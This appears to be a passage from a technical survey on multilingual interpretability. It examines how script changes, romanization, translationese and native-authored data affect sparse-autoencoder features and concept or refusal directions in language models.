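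The baseline doesn't correct for tokens specific to a particular sentence. Some sentences in the June study contain digits or codes, such as "34" and "H5N1", which can look the same in both scripts and would usually be absent from an unrelated sentence. Repeating the comparison without such sentences would show whether these tokens affect the result.

Karne also averaged over all the tokens instead of using only the last one. The four comparisons stayed in the same order, but they no longer separated cleanly from their baselines. The evidence for similar features across scripts is therefore stronger at the end of a sentence, where the model has combined information from the whole text, than at individual words, where the tokens differ.

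### Feature labels fail more often in Serbian

Researchers often rely on automatic labels to tell what an SAE feature represents. A language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". The June study tested whether features with these labels respond to the same content in other languages and scripts.

Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content. The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive for another version of the same sentence:

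| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

Karne used English and Russian to select the features, which gives those languages an advantage. Neither Serbian version has this advantage, so the comparison between Latin and Cyrillic is fair. The features missed the two scripts about equally often at layer 16, but at layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin.

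Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Serbian makes up about 0.2% of web pages, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian web text is in Latin letters. *TUMLU* (2025), a set of exam questions in Turkic languages, gives this explanation some support. Three models answered the same Crimean Tatar questions better in Latin letters than in Cyrillic, and a large collection of web text contains about 21 million Crimean Tatar words in Latin letters but only 2 million in Cyrillic. Neither result isolates the effect of frequency, because tokenizers also split words differently in the two scripts.

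The miss rates suggest that the features behave inconsistently across versions of a text, and more so in the rarer script. They don't show how often a monitor would overlook the labelled concept. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in the sentence in only 58% of them. In the others, the feature had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions.

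### Romanized text and language-associated units

A study of romanization reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined language-associated units, which are neurons or SAE features that respond much more often to some languages than to others. For each unit, they estimated how often it is active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed their entropy:

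$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Verma and colleagues selected units with low entropy across eleven languages. A unit active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and a unit equally active in all eleven has an entropy of 2.4. They then converted the texts to Latin letters with a standard program, selected units again and compared the two sets.

The overlap in units between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3 in languages including Hindi, Chinese and Russian. Romanized text shared almost no units with English, so sharing an alphabet was not enough for the models to process it as English. The average overlap between native and romanized text rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which is still low.

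As a control, the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence and repeated the selection. Many languages kept most of their units, and the overlap was about 0.60 in Llama-3-8B. So not every change to a text lowers the overlap as much as romanization does. The shuffling method may explain some of this stability, because Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, and a program that finds words by their spaces would leave these sentences almost intact. But Korean and languages written in Cyrillic, which do use spaces, were also stable.

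Shuffling word order keeps most of the tokens, whereas romanization replaces them. The control therefore shows that these units depend more on tokens than on word order, but it doesn't separate the effect of script from that of unfamiliar spelling. Verma and colleagues also made two romanized versions, one with accent marks and one without, and these too had limited overlap with each other. Both use Latin letters, so a change of script can't explain the difference, which suggests that spelling matters.

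### Why do the results seem to conflict?

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which features the researchers counted. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence. Verma and colleagues selected units for responding differently to different languages, which excludes any feature that represents a concept equally well in all of them. Their SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature for airports or diseases would fail this test, because no topic appears in nearly every sentence.

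Both results could therefore be true of the same model. Suppose a sentence has 22 active features in each script, of which 19 represent its content and 3 respond to the script. If the content features are the same in both scripts and the script features are all different, the overlap is 19/25, or 0.76. If a researcher counts only the script features, the overlap is 0.

One of Verma and colleagues' interventions supports this explanation. They replaced the activations of neurons selected only for native-script Hindi with those neurons' average values for English. This often made Llama-3.2-1B continue Hindi prompts in English. In Llama-3-8B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 7.7 times its normal value. Doing the same to neurons selected for both native and romanized Hindi raised perplexity by only 6%. The script-specific neurons thus seem to help determine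 which language and script the model writes in, while other parts of the model may represent meaning similarly for both scripts.

The studies also measured activations at different tokens. Karne used the last one, while Verma and colleagues combined information from all of them. A feature that responds to Devanagari letters might be active at every word of a Hindi sentence but not at the final full stop.

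The third difference is how natural the text is. Karne points out that romanization changes both the script and how often a model has seen such text, whereas Serbian speakers use both scripts. Romanized Hindi is common online, but its spelling doesn't always match what a conversion program produces. The Hindi word for "language" is "bhāṣā" in standard romanization and "bhasa" without the accent marks, but people usually write "bhasha". *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) reports that inconsistent spelling makes romanized Urdu harder to translate than Urdu in its own script.

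Verma and colleagues reply that rarity can't be the whole explanation, because larger models understand romanized text. They scored translations into English by comparing them with reference translations, with higher scores being better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 for Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 for romanized Russian, which is good evidence that it can understand the romanized text. The argument is weaker for Hindi, where the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and for Japanese, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.14. Even a good translation score doesn't rule out an effect of frequency on the model's features, because a model can understand a form of text that it has seldom seen.

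Other tests find that romanization has uneven effects. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in four Indian languages, models answered 76.5% of questions correctly in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. One model did equally well in both scripts for Hindi, while another scored 23 percentage points lower on romanized Malayalam.

Romanization can also change the meaning. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of conversion between scripts, notes that conversion can lose information and be hard to reverse. For example, the Chinese words for "buy" (mǎi) and "sell" (mài) both become "mai" without tone marks. If a researcher used these toneless spellings to compare directions for buying and selling, the result would reflect the loss of meaning as well as the change of script.

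Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would count all active features at the last token for native and romanized Hindi, as Karne did for Serbian. The other would select language-associated units separately for Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters. If the two sets of Serbian units overlapped little, the selection of units would explain most of the disagreement, whereas high overlap would make the unusual form of romanized text a better explanation.

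### From active features to concept directions

Neither the overlap of 0.73 nor the overlap below 0.3 is the cosine between two concept directions. Overlap counts features active in a text, while a concept direction depends on how their strength differs between texts with and without the concept. In terms of SAE features, the difference in means is approximately

$$d \approx \sum_f \left(\bar a_f^{+} - \bar a_f^{-}\right) d_f$$

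where $\bar a_f^{+}$ and $\bar a_f^{-}$ are the average strengths of feature $f$ in the two classes. A feature that responds only to Cyrillic letters cancels if it is equally strong in both classes. Two Serbian directions could then be identical even though each script has its own features.

Negation directions can also differ between scripts when the sentences share most of their features. "Ana nije u Madridu." (Ana is not in Madrid) and "Ana je u Madridu." (Ana is in Madrid) probably have most of their active features in common, including those for names and places. Subtracting one set from the other mostly cancels the shared features, so the negation direction might depend on only one or two features. If Latin and Cyrillic text used different features for negation, the two directions could have a cosine near 0 even if the Latin and Cyrillic versions of each sentence had an overlap of 0.8.

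No published study seems to have run the Serbian test on a concept direction. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) comes closest. It applied directions derived from text in its usual form to rewritten versions of that text, including romanized Arabic, and found strong effects in some cases and almost none in others. Romanized Arabic has no standard spelling, so this test is less exact than one in Serbian would be.

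To run the Serbian test, a researcher would write a contrastive dataset in Cyrillic and convert it to Latin letters. As with translated data, the Cyrillic and Latin directions should come from different halves of the pairs. Suppose directions from different halves have a cosine of 0.90 when the script is the same and 0.72 when it differs. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90 gives 0.80, an estimate of the cosine between scripts without sampling noise. In the earlier model, where a direction is a sum of parts, this would mean each direction has a script-specific part half as long as the concept part.

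The effect of changing the script likely depends on the layer. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared native and romanized versions of Hindi and Arabic sentences, averaging over their tokens. The two versions became less similar in later layers, and a classifier could separate them more easily there. This fits Karne's finding that the gap in miss rates between Cyrillic and Latin grows with depth. A concept direction might therefore transfer well between scripts in a middle layer and less well near the output.

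Gurgurov and colleagues also computed a direction for script, the difference between the mean activations for native and romanized text. Adding it to the activations changed the script of the model's answers while mostly preserving their content. A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic also changed answers in several other scripts, including Cyrillic and Greek, to Latin letters.

Script can be a surface confound when it is unevenly distributed between the classes. Suppose the Hindi and Arabic datasets both take their harmful texts from chat messages, which are often romanized, and their harmless texts from news articles in native script. Both harmfulness directions will then contain the direction from native script to Latin letters, which will raise their cosine even though Hindi and Arabic have different native scripts.

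### Hindi–Urdu and Tajik–Persian

Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, but people write Hindi in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Perso-Arabic script. A simple sentence such as "Ana Madrid mein nahin hai" (Ana is not in Madrid) has the same words in both. Formal texts differ more, because Hindi takes many words from Sanskrit while Urdu takes them from Persian and Arabic. A Hindi text may use "pustak" for "book" where an Urdu text would use "kitab", although Hindi speakers also know "kitab". Karne cites these vocabulary differences and the lack of an exact mapping between the scripts as reasons for preferring Serbian.

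Hindi and Urdu could still be useful for concepts such as negation, if a reader of both scripts checks that each pair of sentences contains the same words. With ordinary translations, lower similarity could come from differences in vocabulary as well as script.

Some evidence suggests that models connect the two scripts. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) found Devanagari characters in Urdu words written by several models, including one word for "dogs" that was partly in each script. The paper attributes this to the similar sounds of Hindi and Urdu. But the models also inserted Chinese and Russian words that had the right meaning but didn't sound similar, so mixed scripts alone don't show what kind of connection the models have learned.

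Persian comes closer to the Serbian case because it is one language with two written standards, Perso-Arabic in Iran and Afghanistan and Cyrillic in Tajikistan. However, the Perso-Arabic script often leaves out vowels, while Tajik Cyrillic writes all of them (*Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration*, 2025). For example, the Perso-Arabic letters for "krm" can spell the words for "worm", "cream" or "generosity". A program that converts Perso-Arabic to Cyrillic has to choose the vowels from context, and a wrong choice can change the meaning.

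Merchant and Tang (2025), in *ParsTranslit*, trained a model to convert between the two scripts. It got about 5% of characters wrong from Perso-Arabic to Cyrillic and 4% in the other direction. If the errors were spread evenly, the first rate would affect more than a fifth of five-letter words. Starting from Tajik text is safer because conversion mostly means leaving vowels out, but someone would still need to check the words that distinguish the two classes. Tajik and Iranian vocabulary also differ, so the converted text may not be what an Iranian would write.

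Kazakh, Uzbek and Crimean Tatar may be better for testing whether the Serbian results hold in other languages. *TUMLU* reports that people actively use both Latin and Cyrillic letters for all three, and that automatic conversion makes almost no errors. The main difficulty is the shortage of training text, especially for Crimean Tatar in Cyrillic, where a low cosine might only mean that the model has learned the written form poorly.

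## What does machine translation do to a contrastive dataset?

Unlike converting a text to another script, translation replaces the words and is only supposed to keep the meaning. Researchers often translate an English contrastive dataset so that every language has the same items with the same labels. But translated text has a style of its own, and a translated dataset also inherits any accidental differences between the two classes in English. Both can become part of a concept direction, depending on how they are distributed between the classes, as with names.

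### The marks of translated text

Translationese means the systematic differences between translated text and text originally written in the same language. *Explaining Translationese* (2022) points out that the term is descriptive, not a criticism. Even good translations have these differences. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes four kinds: interference, simplification, explicitation and normalization.

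Interference carries features of the source language into the translation. For example, a literal Swedish translation of "a silly thing happened" is "en fånig sak hände", but Swedish speakers would more naturally write "något fånigt hände" (something silly happened). Simplification replaces varied wording with plainer wording, so someone who "trudged home" may "walk home" in the translation. Explicitation spells out what the original only implied, as when "It was late. We left." becomes "Because it was late, we left." Normalization makes unusual phrasing more regular, so "this dope watch" might become "this nice watch".

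These marks are hard to detect in a single sentence. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, trained classifiers to distinguish professional translations of European Parliament speeches from originals by their grammar. On whole speeches in English and German, the classifiers scored between 74 and 84 out of 100. On segments of about a sentence, they scored only 56 to 61, where guessing would score about 50. Many contrastive datasets consist of single sentences, so a reader might not notice anything wrong with them. But a difference in means averages over many items, so it can pick up a small, consistent difference.

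Language models don't reliably assign translationese a lower probability than idiomatic text either. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 lines of English subtitles that an older translation program, OPUS-MT, had turned into unnatural Swedish. A native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each translation. Sixteen models, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, gave the idiomatic version a higher probability in only 46 to 58% of cases. When the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation, this fell to between 32 and 49%. Discarding sentences that a model assigns a low probability is therefore a poor way to remove translationese from a dataset.

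Newer translation systems do better. An annotator judged GPT-5's translations as good as the human ones in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. These figures probably understate its quality on ordinary text, because the lines were difficult for OPUS-MT.

### When does the style cancel?

Suppose translation adds a style vector $t_L$ to the activations in language $L$, with an average strength of $\tau^{+}$ in the texts with the concept and $\tau^{-}$ in those without it. If $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the class means without this style, the difference in means is

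$$d_L = (\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}) + (\tau^{+} - \tau^{-})\,t_L$$

If translationese is equally strong in both classes, it cancels out, just as a language's offset does. A sentiment dataset can therefore be full of translationese and still give a sentiment direction that contains none of it.

The style doesn't cancel if only one class is translated. A researcher who wants a harmfulness direction in Khmer, for instance, may find plenty of harmless Khmer text online but have to translate the harmful requests from English. Then $\tau^{-}$ is zero, and the direction contains the whole style difference. A probe could reach high accuracy on this dataset by telling translated text from native text, without using harmfulness.

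This difference can be large. Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, trained linear classifiers on sentence vectors from multilingual BERT, again using European Parliament texts. When the vectors were averaged over all tokens, the classifiers distinguished translations from originals with 0.79 to 0.86 accuracy. The highest accuracy was for German translated from Spanish. Borah and colleagues estimated the topic floor for that pair at 0.62, so topic explains some of the accuracy but probably not all.

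The style can raise or lower the cosine between two languages, depending on whether $t_L$ is similar in both. Datasets that were all translated from English may share traces of English. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) tested the reverse direction by training small models on English text translated from 24 languages. A model trained on translations from one language predicted translations from another better if the two source languages had similar syntax. The correlation between syntactic similarity and prediction error was −0.25 for models trained on 100 megabytes of text and −0.23 for models trained on a gigabyte.

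A source language leaves a trace that a model can learn, but the correlations are weak, and some of the effect may come from differences in content. In samples of equal size, the text translated from Telugu mentioned people 45,654 times and the native English text 24,694 times. The experiment also doesn't show that the traces English leaves in Swedish and Thai text are similar in a model's activations.

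### When one class is harder to translate

Even if both classes are translated, one may contain more translation errors than the other, for example because it has more slang and idioms. In Kunz and colleagues' subtitles, OPUS-MT translated "this dope watch", a compliment, as "den här knarkklockan", which means "this drug watch". It translated the sympathetic "Poor little thing" as "Stackars lilla sak", which can sound rude because Swedish uses "sak" only for objects. In a dataset about harmfulness or sentiment, such errors could move a text towards the wrong class.

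Difficult texts may also have a stronger translation style even when the translation is correct. Kunilovskaya measured how difficult each segment was to translate, using features such as grammatical complexity and the number of plausible translations for its words. Together, the features explained between 6 and 21% of the variation in how translated the text looked to the classifier. If a dataset's classes differed by one standard deviation on the combined features, the regression would predict a difference of about 0.24 to 0.46 standard deviations in how translated they looked.

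That is enough to add a style component to a concept direction, though probably not a dominant one. However, the translators were professionals, and difficulty may affect machine translation differently.

### Translating a pair one text at a time

Translation can also change how the texts within an item relate to each other. The best-known demonstration is *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020), which used XNLI as its test set. XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Professional translators had translated the first sentence of each English pair (the premise) separately from the second (the hypothesis) into 14 languages.

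Translating a premise and its hypothesis separately tends to reduce the number of words they share. For example, "The boy ate the cake in the car" implies "The boy ate the cake", but a Spanish translator might write "pastel" for "cake" in one sentence and "tarta" in the other. Both are correct, but the sentences now share one fewer word. English-trained models often use shared words as a sign that the premise implies the hypothesis, so the translated pair looks less like an implication to them.

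To test whether this matters, Artetxe and colleagues trained models on three kinds of data: the original English, English translated into Spanish or Finnish and back again, and the Spanish or Finnish translation itself. They also made a new test set of 2,490 pairs written by native Spanish speakers. The accuracies of the multilingual model XLM-R on the two Spanish test sets were as follows:

| Training data | Spanish translated from English | Original Spanish |
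|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| English translated into Spanish and back | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| English translated into Finnish and back | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Finnish translated from English | 87.1% | 81.1% |

Training on translated text helped with the translated test but made almost no difference to the original one. Even training on translated Finnish helped with translated Spanish, so the benefit came from the text being translated and not from its language. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how much accuracy models lose when they move from English to other languages, because part of the loss came from moving to translated text.

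Artetxe and colleagues did not count the shared words, so their evidence about overlap is indirect. On a test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, the English model RoBERTa scored 64.9% when trained on the original data and 80.6% when trained on data translated into Finnish and back. XLM-R trained on original English predicted an implication for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the non-English pairs, where the correct share was 33.3%. Lower overlap would produce both results. The effect was weaker for question answering, and they suggest this is because the translators of those datasets had seen the question and its text together.

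Machine translation can add unintended differences to a contrastive pair. "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight" differ only in "not", but a program that translates them separately into Spanish may use "terminar" for "finish" in one and "acabar" in the other. When this happens at random, it only adds noise. Translation can also add a consistent difference. German, French and Spanish all have a formal and an informal "you". If a program chose the formal one in polite requests and the informal one in rude requests, directions for politeness in all three languages would contain this contrast, although the English text has only "you". For negation, a researcher can avoid such differences by translating one sentence and editing the translation to make the other.

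### When every language has a copy of the same dataset

PolyRefuse is an example of how differences in the English source carry over into translations. Wang, Wang and colleagues built it to study how models refuse harmful requests in 14 languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). The harmful requests come from three English collections made for safety research (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Google Translate produced the versions in the other 13 languages.

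As a result, the classes differ in more than harmfulness. People wrote or generated the collections for different purposes, so the requests may also differ in topic, length and typical phrasing. If most of the harmful requests asked for a piece of writing, while many of the harmless ones were factual questions, the direction in all 14 languages would include the difference between asking for writing and asking for facts. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, while *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found this for Belarusian but not for Bashkir or Tajik. Differences copied from the English collections could explain some of the similarity.

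Using different items for each language removes only part of this problem. An accidental imbalance, such as a city that happens to appear mostly in the harmful items, will usually differ between two halves of the data. A difference between the collections will be present in both halves. Suppose two languages have unrelated concept parts of length 1, a part of length 1 from the difference between the collections, and a part of length 1 from the particular items. If all these parts are orthogonal, the cosines are

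$$\text{same items: } \frac{1 + 1}{3} = 0.67, \qquad \text{different items: } \frac{1}{3} = 0.33$$

The remaining 0.33 would disappear only if the classes no longer differed in the same way in both languages, for example if the researcher took the harmful and harmless items from one collection and matched them for topic and length.

PolyRefuse also shows that translation can change the form of a request in several languages at once. One English item begins with the command "Create a social media campaign". The French and Spanish versions begin with the infinitives "Créer" and "Crear", and the German version is an infinitive phrase, "eine Kampagne … zu starten". French and Spanish use infinitives for instructions, but the German is an incomplete sentence. If commands became infinitives more often in the harmful class than in the harmless one, this would add a similar grammatical difference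 to all three directions.

Filtering creates another difference between the classes. In each language, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, then drew 128 items per class at random. This was reasonable because they wanted activations related to refusal. But in a language where the model seldom refuses, the remaining requests may be the most blatant ones. They may contain more obvious keywords than the harmful requests in English, which could make the two languages' directions less similar.

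### The same item in training and testing

Translated datasets also make it easy to test a probe on items it was trained on. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 300 English texts and tests it on their Spanish translations. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 numbers can usually fit even random labels for 300 texts. If the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, the probe may classify the Spanish text correctly because its activations are close to those of the English original, which has the same label. High accuracy would then show that the model represents translations similarly, which is a real form of cross-lingual alignment, but not that it has a shared direction for the concept.

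To test for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels of the English texts, give each Spanish translation the same new label as its original, and train and test the probe again. The new labels are unrelated to the concept, so accuracy well above 50% would mean that the probe recognizes items.

A researcher can prevent this problem by dividing the English items into training and test sets before translating them, and keeping all versions of an item, including paraphrases and translations back into English, in the same set. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) follows this principle for directions that represent languages, computing them from one part of a translated dataset and testing them on about 1,000 other sentences per language. PolyRefuse also separates training and test items. This protects its tests of the refusal directions but not the cosines between those directions, because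 the training items in every language come from the same English pool.

Even with separate items, a translated test isn't equivalent to an original one. Zhang and Toral examined three years of a translation competition in which about half of the source texts were already translations. In all 17 translation directions, human judges gave the best system higher scores on those texts than on original ones. Translated text was easier for the translation systems, and it may also be easier for a probe.

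### Can poor translation hide a shared concept?

Translation errors can also make a shared concept look less shared than it is. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the texts with the concept lose it in translation and become like the texts of the other class. The distance between the class means shrinks by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$, and the noise term $q$ from the earlier formula for agreement grows:

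$$q' = \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

The table shows the highest cosine to expect between the concept directions for English and the translated language if the two languages fully share the concept. The values are calculated with $q = 10$, which is about what Scherbakov and colleagues' stories imply.

| Texts that lose the concept | 8 texts per class | 128 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.93 |
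| 30% | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Random losses therefore matter most in small datasets. With 128 texts per class, the cosine would still be 0.84 even if translation lost the concept in half of them. Consistent errors are worse because averaging doesn't remove them. Like the language-specific surface part $m$, they lower the cosine however many texts there are.

Ivanova's data contain a possible example. Three harmful requests printed in translation are commands in English, Belarusian and Tajik. In Bashkir, only one is a command, and the other two use verbal nouns, roughly "the creating of a campaign". If the translation program used verbal nouns mainly in one class, the Bashkir direction would contain a grammatical difference that the English one lacks.

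The classes were also less distinct in Bashkir. Ivanova measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each text's activation is much closer to its own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Ivanova was also least confident in the Bashkir translations, which could explain the low score. But models have probably seen very little Bashkir text, so the model's poor knowledge of the language could explain it instead.

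PolyRefuse suggests that bad translation does not always make classes less distinct. Wang and colleagues report translation quality for eleven languages, and the Yoruba translations were the worst at preserving meaning. Yet Yoruba's silhouette score in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.29, the highest of the seven non-English languages for which they report one. Translation errors concentrated in one class could even have increased the score by giving the two classes different styles.

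A researcher could distinguish poor translation from the model's poor knowledge of the language by having a fluent speaker correct the translations of both classes, then recomputing the direction from the same items. If the cosine with English rose clearly, translation errors had been lowering it. If it didn't, the model's poor knowledge of the language would be the more likely explanation, although both versions would still contain the differences between the English collections.

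### Back-translation and human review

Back-translation is the easiest check. A program translates each text back into English, and the researcher compares the result with the original. Wang and colleagues did this for PolyRefuse, scoring overlap in wording and similarity in meaning out of 100. Dutch scored 47 for wording and 91 for meaning, Thai 21 and 82, and Yoruba 31 and 72.

They checked only the harmful test requests, so the scores can't show whether the harmful class translated worse than the harmless one. That comparison matters most for a concept direction. Scores of 80 for harmful texts and 90 for harmless ones would be more worrying than 80 for both.

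Back-translation also fails to catch translations that are too literal. "Stackars lilla sak" translates back into English as "Poor little thing", which matches the original exactly, although the Swedish can sound rude. A clumsy translation may therefore score higher than an idiomatic one. Kunz and colleagues suggest "Din stackare" instead, which is closer to "You poor thing" and would score lower because the wording differs.

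Human review can catch these errors if the reviewers know the language well. Ivanova reviewed all the translations into the three added languages, Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, relying on Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge. This is better than no review, but someone who reads Bashkir through related languages and Russian loanwords may not notice that a phrase is unnatural. Reviewers should also judge harmful and harmless texts in mixed order and without seeing the English first, because seeing the source makes a literal translation easier to accept.

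Neither check can find differences that were already in the English data, such as those between PolyRefuse's collections.

### Comparing the concept with a translation direction

A more direct check is to compute a direction for translation style and compare it with the concept direction $d_L$. The researcher takes neutral texts in language $L$, some translated and some originally written in $L$, and subtracts the average activation of the originals from that of the translations. A cosine near 0 between the resulting direction and $d_L$ would suggest that the classes don't differ much in translation style.

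If the cosine is not near 0, the researcher can remove the style direction and compare the languages again. Suppose both languages have the same style direction, and the concept directions have cosines of $a$ and $b$ with it. If the original cosine between the concept directions is $c$, the cosine after removal is

$$c' = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

With $c$ = 0.6 and $a$ = $b$ = 0.5, it falls to 0.47. If the two languages have different style directions, the researcher has to remove both from each concept direction, and the formula no longer applies.

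The choice of texts for the style direction matters, as does the system that translated them. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016) reports that classifiers of translated text are much less accurate on a genre or source language they weren't trained on, so a direction from parliamentary speeches may miss the style of translated chat requests. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) trains its classifiers only on human translations, so that they don't learn the patterns of one translation program. But a researcher checking a dataset made with Google Translate would want to include that program's patterns, since they may be what differs between the classes.

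The translated and original texts should also have the same topics. Translating original texts into another language and back is one way to do this. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used this method in 11 languages. In each, they computed a direction from machine-translated to human-written text, hoping to make models write more naturally. But many of their human-written texts came from FLORES, a dataset of professional translations, so their directions partly contrast human translation with machine translation, rather than original text with translated text.

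Cegin and colleagues compared these directions with directions for the languages themselves and found strongly negative cosines for most languages, though the results varied by model. They conclude that text quality is generally not tied to a specific language. However, a strongly negative cosine does indicate a relationship, because it means the machine-translated text lay further along the language's direction than the human text did. Removing translation style could therefore also remove some information about the language.

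Removing a linear direction may not remove all of the style either. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions their classifiers used to tell translations from originals, until accuracy fell to 50%. They then tried the method on the same kind of implication task that Artetxe and colleagues had used, with English text translated into German and back. Accuracy was 65.6% for a model trained and tested on the original text and 58.4% for one trained and tested on the back-translated text. Removing the style directions raised the back-translated score to only 60.1%. Some of the remaining gap may come from meaning lost in translation, but Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues also conclude that a linear classifier can't detect all of translationese.

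Researchers have applied three of these checks (back-translation, human review and held-out items) to refusal directions, but each only partially. No one seems to have compared a concept direction with a translation direction, although Cegin and colleagues' method provides most of what that comparison would need.

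## What does native-authored data fix, and what does it break?

Researchers can keep translation style out of a dataset by collecting texts originally written in each language. But these texts usually don't cover the same topics across languages, as translations do. If Filipino and English texts give different harmfulness directions, the model may represent harm differently in the two languages, or the texts may describe different harms.

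### What counts as native-authored?

Native-authored data is text that speakers of a language wrote in that language rather than translated into it. "Human-written" is a broader term, because it also covers professional translations such as the FLORES sentences that Cegin and colleagues used. A skilled translator can make a text read naturally, but its topic, names and examples still come from the source.

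Transcreation goes further than translation by rewriting a text to suit local readers, but the change can be small. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), the literal Swahili translation of a question about opening a fake bank account uses "akaunti bandia", while a native speaker's localized version uses "akaunti feki". "Feki" comes from English "fake", so the localized wording is closer in form to English than the literal translation is. Transcreation also keeps the purpose of each English item, so it doesn't remove accidental differences between the two classes of the English data.

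Text that a language model writes directly in a language isn't native-authored either, although nobody translated it. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* found that a classifier for detecting translated text also flagged some generated English. This may be noise from one dataset, since a classifier trained on other texts flagged almost no generated English.

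### Different languages, different topics

Native writing removes the traces of English grammar, the errors of translation programs and the copied items. But if the harmful and harmless texts come from different collections, as in PolyRefuse, the direction will still include the difference between the collections.

The new problem is the mix of topics. Let $v_c$ be the difference between the average activation for harm of type $c$ and the average for harmless texts, and let $p_{L,c}$ be the share of that type among the harmful texts in language $L$. The difference in means is then

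$$d_L = \sum_c p_{L,c}\, v_c$$

Two languages can have different harm directions because their prompts contain different shares of each type of harm, even if the model represents every type identically in both. For the Aya Red-teaming dataset, described in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote harmful prompts and labeled each harm as global or local. One local example is a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't be educated. Local harms make up 19% of the Arabic prompts and 49% of the Filipino ones.

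Suppose that global harms have one direction, and that Arabic and Filipino local harms each have their own. If these three directions are equally long and orthogonal, the cosine between the Arabic and Filipino harmfulness directions is 0.70. If each pair of the three has a cosine of 0.8 instead, the cosine between the harmfulness directions is 0.96. Topic mix therefore affects the comparison most when the model represents the harms quite differently.

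### Gold vs. Translation

The most careful comparison of native and translated data uses test scores rather than activations. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a test translated from English can stand in for one written in the language itself. They used DeepL translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on these translations and on tests from six native sources. One source covers two languages, so there were seven pairings of native and translated tests.

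They first checked whether the native and translated tests rank the models in the same order, using Kendall's $\tau_b$. It is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. But strong models do well on almost any test, so similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Thellmann and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression:

$$\text{native score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{model size}) + \beta_2\,(\text{reading score}) + \beta_3\,(\text{translated MMLU score})$$

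The reading score comes from Belebele, a comprehension test in the same language. The question is how much more of the variation in native scores the regression explains when it includes translated MMLU.

| Native test | Language | Ranking agreement | Added share of variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and professional exams) | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8% | robust |
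| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4% | robust |
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (a broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1% | robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9% | marginal |
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts (people and events) | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5% | none |

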